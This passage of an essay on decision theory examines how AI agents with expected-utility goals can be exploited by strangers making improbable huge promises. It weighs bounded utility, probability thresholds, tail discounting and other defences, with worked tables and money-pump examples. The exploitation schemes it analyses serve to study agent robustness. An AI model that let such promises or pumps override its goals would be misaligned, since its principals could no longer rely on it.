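The model also leaves out buyers who inspect the agent and pay it for having a new goal. Such a payment would make the agent's observations depend on how it has modified itself, which Everitt and colleagues assume cannot happen. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are private. Without it, a realistic agent can have good reason to sell. The paperclip maximiser that accepts 1,000 paperclips is such an agent. It foresees that it will stop making paperclips, and accepts because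 it judges the result by its present goal.

Realistic agents in this model would still be safe from the stranger, but for another reason. The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, so the total has a maximum, which is 100 for the chess program. Suppose the stranger promises it a win in every future game if it stops caring about chess. Keeping its goal is worth 60, and giving it up is worth 100 if he is honest and 10 if he is not, so it would accept only if it were more than about 56% confident that he is honest. If its confidence is one in a million, no promise could persuade it to give up its goal, because no outcome is worth more than 100 to it.

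## Does a limit on utility protect an agent from huge promises?

Every expected-utility maximiser with bounded utility, meaning a utility function with a finite maximum and minimum, has some of the chess program's protection against the stranger. A lower maximum protects an agent better, but it also changes how the agent treats gambles that don't involve strangers.

### The lowest credence at which a promise can work

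Let M be the agent's maximum utility. The most the stranger can promise is a reward that raises B to M. If the agent's credence in the promise is p, the expected utility of choosing B is then

p × M + (1 − p) × U(B)

This is greater than U(A) only if

p > (U(A) − U(B)) / (M − U(B))

If A has a utility of 10, B has a utility of 4 and the maximum utility M is 100, the threshold is 6/96, or 6.25%. At any lower credence, the agent chooses A, whatever the stranger promises. The threshold falls as the maximum rises.

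| Maximum utility | Credence above which a promise can reverse the choice of A over B |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 6 in a million |
| 1 trillion | 6 in a trillion |

A minimum on utility gives similar protection against threats. If the agent's utility cannot fall below −100, a threat can make it give up A for B only if its credence in the threat is above 6/110, or about 5.5%. An agent with a maximum but no minimum could reject the stranger's promises and still give in to a large enough threat.

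Bounded utility limits the exploit but doesn't prevent it. Razdan writes that it blocks the exploit because "no promised reward can exceed the bound". But the reward multiplied by the agent's credence in the promise only has to exceed the difference in utility between the two options. With a maximum utility of 100 and a credence of one in a million, the stranger can add almost 0.0001 to an option's expected utility. That is enough to make the agent choose an option worth 9.99995 over one worth 10, but not B at 4 over A at 10.

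*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) makes the same point about Pascal's mugger. An agent with bounded utility would pay the mugger some amount whatever he promised. It would not hand over everything at once, though it might if he kept coming back. Suppose 100,000 strangers each ask our agent to give up 0.00008 units of utility for a one-in-a-million chance of reaching its maximum. It accepts every offer and goes from 10 units to 2, with less than a 10% chance that any of the offers succeeds.

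A limit on utility protects the agent from making large sacrifices for promises it hardly believes, but not from making small sacrifices for them. The size of a sacrifice depends on how much the agent minds it. If the agent barely minds disclosing a secret, a limit will do little to stop a stranger from getting it to disclose one.

### Objections to a limit

Razdan doubts that rationality requires bounded utility. One of his examples is a paperclip-maximising AI, which might value each additional paperclip and never have enough.

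However, an agent can always want more paperclips and still have a maximum. Suppose its utility for n paperclips is

100 × n / (n + 1,000)

An agent with limited utility might assign 50 to 1,000 paperclips, 90 to 9,000 and 99 to 99,000. More is always better, but no number is worth 100. This agent ranks sure outcomes as a paperclip maximiser with unlimited utility does, and differs from it only in the gambles it accepts. It would rather have 9,000 paperclips for certain than an 89% chance of any larger number. A designer who wants the agent to take that gamble when the number is large enough can't give it this utility function.

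Razdan cites Cowen and High for another objection, that a reward might extend the bound itself by giving the agent a longer life or more computing power. This works against a limit on utility per day. If each day is worth at most 1, the stranger can promise a billion more days. But a limit on the utility of whole outcomes still holds, because "B and a billion more days" is also an outcome and cannot be worth more than M. The stranger might instead promise to raise M, but an agent that judges changes to its utility function by its present goals will value that at no more than its present M.

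Razdan's last objection is that a limit is ad hoc because it changes what the agent wants to rescue the decision theory. The best reply comes from the axioms of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow utility to rise without limit if every prospect has finitely many outcomes, but Kosonen shows that continuity rules this out if prospects can have infinitely many.

If utility has no upper limit, there are outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and we can make them the prizes in a St. Petersburg game, G, which has infinite expected utility. Suppose the agent prefers G to outcome A, and A to outcome B. Continuity requires some mixture of G and B to be exactly as good as A. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of G has infinite expected utility, so any mixture that includes G is better than A. If utility has an upper limit M, G is worth at most M and this conflict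 with continuity doesn't arise.

Someone could reply that continuity should apply only to finite gambles, since the stranger's offer has just two outcomes. But games with infinitely many outcomes also expose an unlimited agent to a money pump, which Kosonen takes from Russell and Isaacs. The agent holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with slightly improved prizes. Once it knows its prize, it can pay $100 to exchange the prize for a ticket to the ordinary game, and it will, because every finite prize is worth less to it than another game. Before the game, it can pay $50 to keep its ticket and receive no more offers. It foresees the later exchange, so it pays $50 for a ticket it could have kept for nothing. An unlimited agent can avoid money pumps made of finite gambles, as the stranger's target did, but it can't avoid this one. The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues for bounded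 utility from Vann McGee's proof that, under reasonable assumptions, unlimited agents can be exploited in this sort of way.

These results give a decision theorist a reason unrelated to muggers to accept a limit on utility. They don't determine where the limit is, since a maximum of a trillion would satisfy the axioms as well as 100. A designer who chooses 100 because it prevents strangers' promises from swaying the agent is still fitting the agent's utilities to the problem.

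### The devil's tickets

An agent with a maximum utility of 100 also turns down some gambles that look very attractive. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) argues that every theory that avoids this has some other problem. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After an hour you have made 50,000 trades, and you almost certainly die that night.

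The table adds two ways of valuing the tickets, by the expected number of years and by the expected utility for someone whose utility for n years is 100 × n / (n + 5), which never reaches 100.

| Trades | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected utility with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 66.60 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 95.05 |
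| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 99.20 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 99.55 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99,501 | 99.50 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^−21 | about 10^49,978 | almost 0 |

Someone who maximises expected years takes every trade, while someone with the limited utility function stops after four. They would refuse the fifth even if the devil offered a billion billion years instead of 100,000, because no number of years at that probability has an expected utility above 99.501.

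Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to rank prospects has at least one of three properties. They define each property using prospects that give the agent either a payoff or nothing.

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is some finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there is some payoff x and some slight decrease from p to q such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
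- Non-transitivity: there are prospects such that the first is better than the second and the second is better than the third, but the first is not better than the third.

Suppose a theory isn't timid. Then, on some definition of a slight decrease in probability, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease. We start with x for certain and repeatedly lower the probability slightly, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the last. With the devil's steps of 0.1%, it takes about 13,800 trades to get from certainty to one in a million, and a finite number will reach any other positive probability. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. Since this works for any x and any positive final probability, the theory is reckless.

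The steps can take the probability below a level such as one half, even if they get smaller as they approach it. Once the probability is close to one half, one slight decrease brings it to one half and another takes it below.

### What choice stability costs

The stranger's offer fits the definition of recklessness if we treat B as getting nothing. A is then a sure gain, and the promise is a tiny chance of a larger one. If a rule is reckless when we measure gains from B, the stranger can always find a promise that makes the agent give up A, whatever positive credence the agent has in him, as long as B doesn't spoil the reward.

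For expected utility theory, being reckless and being reversible at every positive credence are equivalent, because each happens exactly when utility has no maximum.

Suppose an agent has full choice stability, even for close choices. Its rule can't be reckless, because a reckless rule would give up A for some promise that the agent hardly believes. By Beckstead and Thomas's argument, the rule must then be timid or non-transitive. Timidity alone is not enough for full choice stability. The agent with a maximum of 100 is timid, but a stranger can still reverse its choice between 10 and 9.99995. A rule that ignores small probabilities is also timid, but it can protect close choices.

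Being cautious about risk does not avoid the problem. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets an agent weight a good outcome by less than its probability. If our agent squares the probability, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion. The stranger then has to promise more than 6 trillion units instead of 6 million, which he can do if utility has no maximum.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to other writers. Someone who prefers each of the devil's tickets to the one before, but the first to the last, has circular preferences and is vulnerable to a money pump.

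Timidity is less obviously a defect when only one person's lifespan is at stake. In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis finds timidity much harder to accept when we choose for others. If each ticket saves ten times as many lives as the one before, at only slightly lower odds, it seems clearly better to keep trading.

In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A timid rule might rank this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Suppose we change the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives, but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This seems a clear improvement. We can keep making such changes, each time multiplying the main number by ten and reducing the number saved after a failure by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves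 nobody. A transitive timid rule must reject at least one of these changes, even though each reduces the number saved by at most one and, if the mechanism is activated, will almost certainly multiply it by ten.

A limit can also make an agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect, which could make it easier to manipulate. Suppose the paperclip maximiser with the formula above can either make 1,000 paperclips for certain or make none and hope that a stranger keeps his promise of a vast number. If there are no other paperclips in the universe, it will make the 1,000 unless it thinks the stranger is more than 50% likely to keep his word. If a factory in another galaxy has already made 99,000, the threshold is only about 1%, because the agent is already near its maximum and another 1,000 paperclips would hardly matter. If a billion already exist, the threshold is about one in a million.

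Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a bounded utility function that avoids this dependence. The utility of n happy lives is −2^(−n), which rises towards 0 as n grows but never reaches it. Adding the same number of distant lives to every outcome does not change how the function ranks gambles. But if unhappy lives can outnumber happy ones, n can be negative. For distant lives still not to matter, the curve must then keep bending down as n falls, so utility has no lower bound. An agent with this function could resist promises of happy lives but still give in to threats of unhappy ones.

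### The case for recklessness

Some philosophers conclude that we should accept recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas point out that our intuitions about it may be unreliable, because nobody can really imagine such large payoffs. We also suspect a trick when someone describes a tiny chance of an enormous reward. If there were no trick, the reckless choice might be reasonable.

Hayden Wilkinson has defended recklessness, under the name of fanaticism, with an argument about the ancient Indus Valley. Archaeologists know less about it than about ancient Egypt, so we are very uncertain how much good and bad it contained. Suppose we reject recklessness, and so judge that a tiny chance of an enormous good is no better than some modest good for certain. As Russell presents it, the argument then goes as follows:

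1. We add our uncertainty about the Indus Valley to both options. If it is spread out in the right way, the risky option now gives at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total of good, and a higher chance of reaching some totals.
2. When one prospect is related to another in this way, it is better. This principle is called stochastic dominance. So with our uncertainty included, the risky option is better.
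3. Suppose we could find out exactly what happened in the Indus Valley. Whatever we learned, it would add the same fixed amount to both options, so we would go back to judging that the risky option is no better.

We would therefore know that any discovery would make us withdraw our judgement, yet we would have to keep that judgement until we had done the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness.

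Russell shows that the premises cannot all be true. Step 3 is absurd only if we accept what he calls Negative Reflection, the principle that one option is not better than another if, for some question, it would not be better whatever the answer. But given stochastic dominance, recklessness conflicts with this principle because it allows a gamble like G that is better than each of its possible outcomes. If two such gambles are independent and identical except that the second has slightly higher prizes, the second is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever prize the second gives, that prize is worse than the first gamble, so by Negative Reflection the second is not better. Stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection therefore imply that recklessness is false, and Wilkinson can't use both to defend it.

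This doesn't settle the matter in favour of a limit. A weaker principle, which applies only when a question has finitely many answers, avoids the contradiction. Together with other plausible assumptions, including that distant facts we can't affect don't matter, it implies recklessness about gains or about losses. Russell thinks the stronger principles, along with standard axioms, support bounded utility, but he finds every consistent view strange and does not claim to know which is true.

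Someone who accepts recklessness must also explain what to do about infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite one must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain nobody can achieve infinite value. If it has reckless values, it will probably devote nearly all its resources to looking for a way to achieve it instead of building a utopia, and will continue until it is completely certain that no way exists.

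### Limits when many people are affected

Kosonen raises a different objection to bounded utility, which applies to agents that want to maximise everyone's total well-being. With a limit, the same increase in the total counts for less when the total is already large. She shows that such an agent will sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides the well-being of Ann and Ben, and each is better off with a prospect that gives them more expected well-being. The agent's utility for a total well-being of t is 100 × t / (t + 10).

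| | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being of each | Agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | both get 11 | both get 0 | 5.5 | 34.4 |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets 10, Ben 0 | Ann gets 0, Ben 10 | 5 | 50 |

Ann and Ben would both do better with shared luck, but the agent chooses opposite luck because it guarantees a total of 10. Kosonen argues that the conflict also arises if people are averse to risks to their own well-being. She finds that ignoring small probabilities can lead to the same kind of conflict, so the conflict gives us no reason to do that instead of limiting utility.

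The objection matters only for an agent that adds up well-being across people. A paperclip maximiser with a limit isn't choosing on anyone's behalf.

An agent might also be unsure whether its utility should have a limit. Beckstead and Thomas show that if it treats this like any other uncertainty and maximises expected utility, its overall utility function will be a weighted sum of the candidates. The sum has no maximum if even one candidate has none. Suppose the agent gives 99% of the weight to a function with a maximum of 100 and 1% to one without, and both put A at 10 and B at 4. If the agent gives the stranger's promise a one-in-a-million chance of being kept, the stranger can still reverse its choice by promising about 600 million units on the unlimited scale. To keep the protection of a limit, the agent would have to handle this uncertainty differently, for example by acting only on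 the candidate it finds most likely.

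## Can an agent safely ignore very small probabilities?

A designer who does not want to limit what outcomes can be worth can instead change the decision rule so that the agent ignores sufficiently improbable outcomes. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 for the St. Petersburg game, whose largest prizes are also its least likely. Philosophers now call it probability discounting. It leaves the agent's utilities unchanged, which avoids the objection that the designer altered how much the agent values outcomes just to rescue the theory.

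Kosonen illustrates the appeal of ignoring very small probabilities with a story in which Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings an enormous number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Pascal accepts all 20 million tosses because the number of planets is large enough to outweigh the odds, although the chance that heads ever comes up is less than one in a googolplex. His choice almost certainly leads to a billion years of agony, which counts against the common defense of expected utility that it almost always does best in the long run.

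### How the rule works

Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rationality does not require us to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Under his principle of rationally negligible probabilities, each gamble has some threshold, and the agent may ignore any outcome less likely than that. The threshold can differ between agents and between decisions. Smith permits but does not require this discounting, whereas Monton says in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities.

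The simplest version has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each act, with the agent's credence in each.
2. Cross out every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion until they add up to one.
4. Calculate expected utilities with the new probabilities and choose the act with the highest.

The agent does not come to believe that the outcomes it crosses out are impossible. It only chooses as if they were.

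Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and the stranger promises 8 million units for choosing B. The agent gives "B and the fortune" a probability of one in a million, so it discards that outcome. The probability of B alone then rises from 0.999999 to 1, which makes choosing B worth 4, so the agent chooses A, which is worth 10. A larger promise would not help the stranger, because the agent discards the outcome before it considers the reward.

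The same promise can succeed if the threshold is lower. The naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet suggested one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton would ignore anything less likely than about one in 2 quadrillion. Razdan uses one in 10 billion as an illustration.

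| Threshold | Stranger's promise (one in a million) | Promise to Bostrom's Pascal (one in 10 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | ignored | ignored |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | ignored | ignored |
| Razdan: 1 in 10 billion | counted | ignored |
| Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion | counted | ignored |

At Razdan's threshold, the agent disregards nothing, so any promise of more than 6 million units still makes it choose B. Razdan writes that an agent with a threshold cannot be exploited, because it will disregard any promise whose probability falls below the threshold. But a stranger whose promise has a probability at or above Razdan's threshold can still make the agent give up A for B, and never has to offer much more than 60 billion units to do so.

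Smith's principle may not apply to the stranger's offer. He developed it for games with infinitely many outcomes, in particular the Pasadena game, whose expected utility is undefined. Kosonen notes that Smith thinks the threshold might not apply to prospects with finitely many outcomes, and the stranger's offer has two.

### A threshold based on the agent's reliability

Razdan wants a threshold that is not arbitrary, so he sets it at the agent's probability that its own reasoning has failed catastrophically, for example through a hardware fault, a hallucination or corrupted software. Engineers could estimate this probability from the failure rates of the system's parts. Razdan suggests it might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system.

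Oddly, this means that a more reliable agent has to take more promises seriously, because its threshold is lower. Razdan recommends that groups of agents decide together, since a majority is less likely to fail than a single member. Suppose three independent agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing. The chance that at least two fail is about 3 in 100 million. Each agent alone would ignore the stranger's one-in-a-million promise, but as a committee they would have to count it, and if their utilities had no upper limit they would accept it.

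Razdan allows designers to set the threshold higher for safety. A threshold of one in 10,000 would stop this promise, but the designer could no longer justify that number by the failure probability. The designer would be choosing it because it makes the agent reject strangers' promises, which is the sort of arbitrariness Razdan set out to avoid. He also recommends an optional limit on utility. An agent with a maximum utility of 100 rejects this promise even without a threshold.

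He counts malicious deception as a possible failure, but the agent is 99.9999% sure that the stranger is lying. If ordinary lies counted as failures, the threshold would be so high that the agent would ignore almost everything. A threshold like 10⁻¹⁰ therefore makes sense only if ordinary lies are excluded.

### Can evidence revive a hypothesis?

Razdan compares his threshold to the event horizon of a black hole. He says that once a hypothesis is less likely than cognitive failure, no evidence can raise it back above the threshold, because cognitive failure will always explain the evidence better.

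We can check this with Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change credences. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply the ratio of their prior probabilities by the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under each. Suppose a hypothesis H has a prior probability of 10⁻¹², and the hypothesis that the agent's reasoning has failed has a prior of 10⁻¹⁰, so failure starts out 100 times as likely. The agent then observes something that is certain if H is true but has a probability of 10⁻⁶ if its reasoning has failed.

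(10⁻¹² / 10⁻¹⁰) × (1 / 10⁻⁶) = 10,000

H is now 10,000 times as likely as failure, though it may still be unlikely overall if a third hypothesis explains the evidence better. With these priors, Razdan's claim holds only if failure makes the evidence at least a hundredth as probable as H does.

Seeing something very improbable often gives an agent no reason to doubt its senses. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order a deck of cards, so when an agent shuffles a deck and turns over the cards, it finds them in an order to which it had given a probability far below 10⁻¹⁰. A fault in its vision could have shown it any order, so seeing this one is no reason to suspect a fault.

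Razdan could imagine a fault that would be certain to show the agent exactly this order. But it is only one of a vast number of possible faults, so its prior probability is a tiny part of the 10⁻¹⁰, and specifying it does not make a fault a more likely explanation of the order.

Razdan is right about evidence that a failure or a lie would produce just as easily. If the stranger swears that he is honest, the agent learns little, since a liar would swear the same thing. The agent might learn much more if the stranger paid a small part of the reward in advance.

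Even if Razdan's claim were true, it would not follow that the agent should ignore H. He says that an agent that takes H seriously must take failure even more seriously, and so lose confidence in its decisions. But an agent whose reasoning has failed has no reason to think that A is better than B, or the reverse. If failure affects the value of both options equally, it cancels out, and H can still determine which is better.

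### Objections to any threshold

Monton thinks that each person can choose a threshold within reason, so no single number is correct. This answers the charge that the number is arbitrary, but not the objection that every number gives bad results in some cases. In the last section's example, the devil repeatedly multiplied the years on a dying person's ticket by ten and reduced its probability by 0.1%. Someone who maximises expected years but ignores probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰ would accept about 23,000 trades before refusing one, and would by then be almost certain to die that night. Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas the general point that no threshold rules out every objectionable gamble without also ruling out acceptable ones. She thinks a vague threshold might help somewhat.

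Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* objects that the rule also makes the agent's principles change abruptly. If two missile launchers differed only in their chance of success, the agent would choose one with a 50% chance over one with a 49% chance. For the same reason, it would choose a one-in-100,000 chance over a one-in-200,000 chance. Once both chances are below the threshold, the agent no longer treats a higher chance of success as a reason to choose a launcher.

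The post's own solution is to distinguish known chances from uncertainty about how the world works. We know the odds of a fair roulette wheel, but nobody has a model of the world on which one mugger in a billion tells the truth. Evidence about such things is usually too coarse to support an exact credence, so we may sometimes round a very low credence down to zero. The threshold is wherever we can no longer use the evidence to tell nearby probabilities apart, and the same principles of choice apply on both sides of it.

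This fits the stranger well. The agent may be unable to tell whether one in a million or one in a billion is the better estimate of the probability that he is honest. But neither is zero, so the imprecision alone does not show that the agent should use zero. The post suggests that rationality may be more permissive in such cases, which would allow the agent to refuse but not require it.

Small known chances are a harder case. In an example the post takes from Chappell, an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people could each launch a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody launches. If everyone launches, there is about a 63% chance that at least one missile works.

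In reply to a similar worry about nuclear meltdowns, Razdan says that most catastrophic risks are far above his threshold and that specialists can do separate safety analyses of the rest with other thresholds. His threshold of one in 10 billion would indeed let each person launch, but the problem returns with 100 billion missiles that each have a one-in-100-billion chance.

Kosonen describes the same problem for harms. Someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, and everyone enjoys a moment of excitement. Each person's risk from the falling bullet is negligible, so each person's prospect looks better with the shot, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

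### Dividing up the possibilities

A risk can be above or below the threshold depending on how we divide it. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 risk of a disaster this century, spread evenly over time. The risk is about 1 in 5 billion in any given minute and 1 in 316 billion in any given second. An agent with Razdan's threshold would count the disaster if it considered the century as a whole or each minute separately, but would ignore it if it considered each second separately. Barrington (2022) concludes in *Deontological decision theory* that agents who ignore improbable states cannot escape this dependence on how we describe the world.

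Buffon's threshold has the same problem. A man who ignores a one-in-10,000 daily risk of death has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, if the risk stays constant.

Ignoring very small probabilities can cause problems when an agent makes many choices in a row. Kosonen reports that Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), and that Nicholas Smith and Monton both replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. A driver who considers a single trip might decide that a seat belt isn't worth the trouble, but the risk across all her trips is large enough to count. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* also treats wearing a seat belt as a way to reduce an overall risk.

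However, this reply leaves the agent vulnerable to strangers' promises. Suppose an agent with a threshold of one in 10,000 meets the thousand strangers from the earlier example, who each promise 8 million units for choosing B. If it considers the promises separately, it ignores them all. If it considers them together, the chance that one of the strangers will deliver is about one in 1,000, which is above the threshold. It then accepts all thousand promises, as an expected-utility maximiser would, and almost certainly loses 6,000 units. To stay protected against such offers, the agent would have to explain why car trips are relevantly similar to each other but strangers' promises are not.

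Whether an outcome is improbable also depends on how we divide outcomes, since every outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This usually works, but it fails in her example of a dart that could land anywhere on a board, where each point has a different utility. Every outcome then has a probability of zero, so an agent that ignores probabilities below any positive threshold would ignore every outcome.

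### Choosing the worse option

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Rethink Priorities imagines two missiles that each have a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying an asteroid. The only difference is that whoever succeeds with the first also receives a billion dollars. The first missile dominates the second, but an agent that ignores such a small chance of success is indifferent between them.

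We could let improbable outcomes break ties, so that the agent takes the first missile. The agent would also need this tie-breaker to choose a launcher with a one-in-a-billion chance of success over one with half that chance. But Rethink Priorities asks why an agent that knows these probabilities and uses them to break ties shouldn't also use them to decide whether to launch anything.

Kosonen finds that tie-breaking does not prevent every violation of dominance. For example, suppose the agent's threshold is one in a million, and it can choose between two coin tosses.

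- Plain toss: it gets 5 on heads and 10 on tails.
- Toss with a bonus: it gets 5 on heads. On tails, it gets 10 and draws one of ten million tickets, each worth a slightly different bonus between 0 and 1.

The toss with a bonus is never worse than the plain toss and is better whenever the coin lands tails. But each possible total on tails has a probability of only one in 20 million, so the agent ignores them all. Only the 5 on heads remains, and the agent scales its probability up to 1. It values the toss with a bonus at 5 and the plain toss at 7.5. These values differ, so the tie-breaker never applies.

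Smith has a condition meant to stop agents from discarding every outcome. As Razdan describes it, the threshold must be no higher than the probability of the gamble's most likely outcome. The example satisfies this condition because heads has a probability of one half.

A stranger could exploit this without lying or promising much. If the agent prefers the plain toss to a sure 6, the stranger can make it take the 6 instead by adding the bonus to the toss, even though the bonus makes the toss better.

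### Trimming the extremes

Kosonen compares several versions of discounting.

| Version | What the agent does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | ignores improbable outcomes | depends on how we divide outcomes, and violates dominance |
| Lexical discounting | ignores improbable outcomes except to break ties | still violates dominance in some cases |
| State discounting | ignores improbable states | depends on how we divide states, and violates dominance or ranks options in a circle |
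| Tail discounting | ignores the extreme best and worst of a prospect | violates independence |

Tail discounting is one of the more plausible ways to ignore very small probabilities. The agent ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best. It finds the highest utility that it has a non-negligible chance of reaching or exceeding, and treats anything better as worth only that much. It limits the worst outcomes in the same way. Pruss (2022) proposes a similar procedure and points out that it neglects only the outliers, not every possibility with a small probability.

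This solves the problem with the bonus. Each total on tails is improbable by itself, but the agent has a 50% chance of getting more than 10. It trims only the very highest bonuses and values the toss at about 7.75. If the agent's threshold is above one in a million, it still gives the stranger's promise no value, because the fortune is a single outlier.

The remaining problem is independence, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is placed in the same larger gamble. Placing an option in a gamble lowers the probabilities of its outcomes, which can push an outcome below the threshold where the agent ignores it.

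Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in 100,000. It is promised a million units for choosing B, and it gives the promise a 2 in 100,000 chance of being kept. That chance is above the threshold, so the promise adds 20 to B's original value of 4, and the agent prefers B, now worth 24, to A. Now a trader tosses two coins. If both land heads, the agent gets A, and otherwise it gets an outcome worth 0. The trader also announces that if both coins land heads, the agent may swap A for B with the promise.

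| | Keep A | Swap for B with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tosses | 2.5 | 1 |
| After two heads | 10 | 24 |

Before the tosses, the chance of getting the fortune by swapping is only one in 200,000, so the agent ignores it. It values a plan to swap at 1 unit (a quarter of 4) and a plan to keep A at 2.5 units (a quarter of 10). But it foresees that it would swap after two heads, so it will pay up to 1.5 units now for the trader to withdraw his offer. This is a money pump, because the agent could have had the same prospect for free by refusing to swap.

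Kosonen thinks such money pumps may be the hardest problem for every version of discounting. Evaluating similar choices together does not help. An agent could avoid the loss through resolute choice, which means deciding in advance not to swap and keeping to that decision even though it would later prefer to swap. Kosonen examines this and other responses, and concludes that discounting's problems undermine it as a theory of instrumental rationality.

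The stranger's original target accepts his promise but is safe from this money pump. An agent that discounts small probabilities can ignore the stranger but lose money to the trader.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith observes that people ignore small risks every day, but that expected utility theory cannot accommodate this. He proposes that agents may ignore abnormal risks, whatever their probability. A possibility is abnormal, in his sense, if, given the agent's evidence, it would need much more explanation than its absence would.

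When one of a million lottery tickets is drawn, each ticket is very unlikely to win, but we don't need a special explanation of why a particular ticket won. Suppose instead that an engineer has tested some building materials for radiation and found none. If they turned out to be highly radioactive, we would need a special explanation. The possibility that the materials are highly radioactive may therefore be negligible when the possibility that a particular ticket wins is not, even if the two are equally probable.

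In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith permits an agent to maximise expected utility either over all states or over only those whose abnormality does not exceed some threshold. In one of his examples, someone chooses between two grocery shops. The route to the first passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so taking it slightly raises the chance of colliding with an envoy's car and indirectly causing a nuclear war. Smith thinks it would be reasonable to ignore this risk and choose the shop by its distance and prices.

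Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the rule can permit a dominated option, as other forms of discounting do. Smith replies that we could accept this or use ordinary expected utility to break ties. Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the rule lets people ignore serious risks, such as Lyme disease in its early stages. Smith answers that what counts as abnormal depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the disease when she books a holiday, but if she finds a bite, she may have to consider it.

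The rule also differs in that an agent cannot dismiss a risk by dividing it into smaller ones. Smith measures abnormality so that "X or Y" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. A disaster this century is therefore as abnormal as a disaster in whichever second it would be least abnormal. Critics object that risks do add up, since a thousand small risks are together worse than one. Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* that reinterpreting the theory can partly avoid this criticism.

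Smith's rule would probably allow the agent to ignore the stranger, even though one in a million is far above Razdan's threshold. If he really were handing out fortunes for choosing B, we would need a good explanation of why, but we would need hardly any explanation if he were lying. But the rule also permits the agent to maximise expected utility over all states and accept the offer, so a designer who wanted it to refuse would have to rule that option out. The rule also doesn't protect the agent from a long shot with known odds, such as an honest lottery with an enormous prize.

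### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, sets no threshold for ignoring small probabilities. He asks only that agents reject an option if another stochastically dominates it, meaning the other is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. This seems too weak to guide ordinary decisions. If an agent can have 10 for certain or toss a coin for 24 or nothing, the toss has the higher expected value, but neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the certain option is more likely to yield at least 10 and the toss is more likely to yield at least 20.

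Tarsney answers that many agents care about the total value in the world, and are very uncertain how much there is apart from the effects of their own choice. Suppose this background value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its distance from zero follows an exponential distribution with an average of 100 units. The table shows the chance that the total reaches various levels.

| Total of at least | Sure 10, no background | Coin toss, no background | Sure 10, with background | Coin toss, with background |
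|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 100% | 100% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 20 | 0% | 50% | 45.2% | 46.4% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 33.5% | 34.4% |

With the background included, the coin toss has the better chance at every level, including those not in the table, so the agent must now choose it. Expected utility theory also recommends the toss. Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected value will come to dominate if there is enough background uncertainty of a suitable kind. In particular, the extremes must be likely enough. If the background followed a bell curve, the toss would never dominate, because it would always have a higher chance of the very worst totals.

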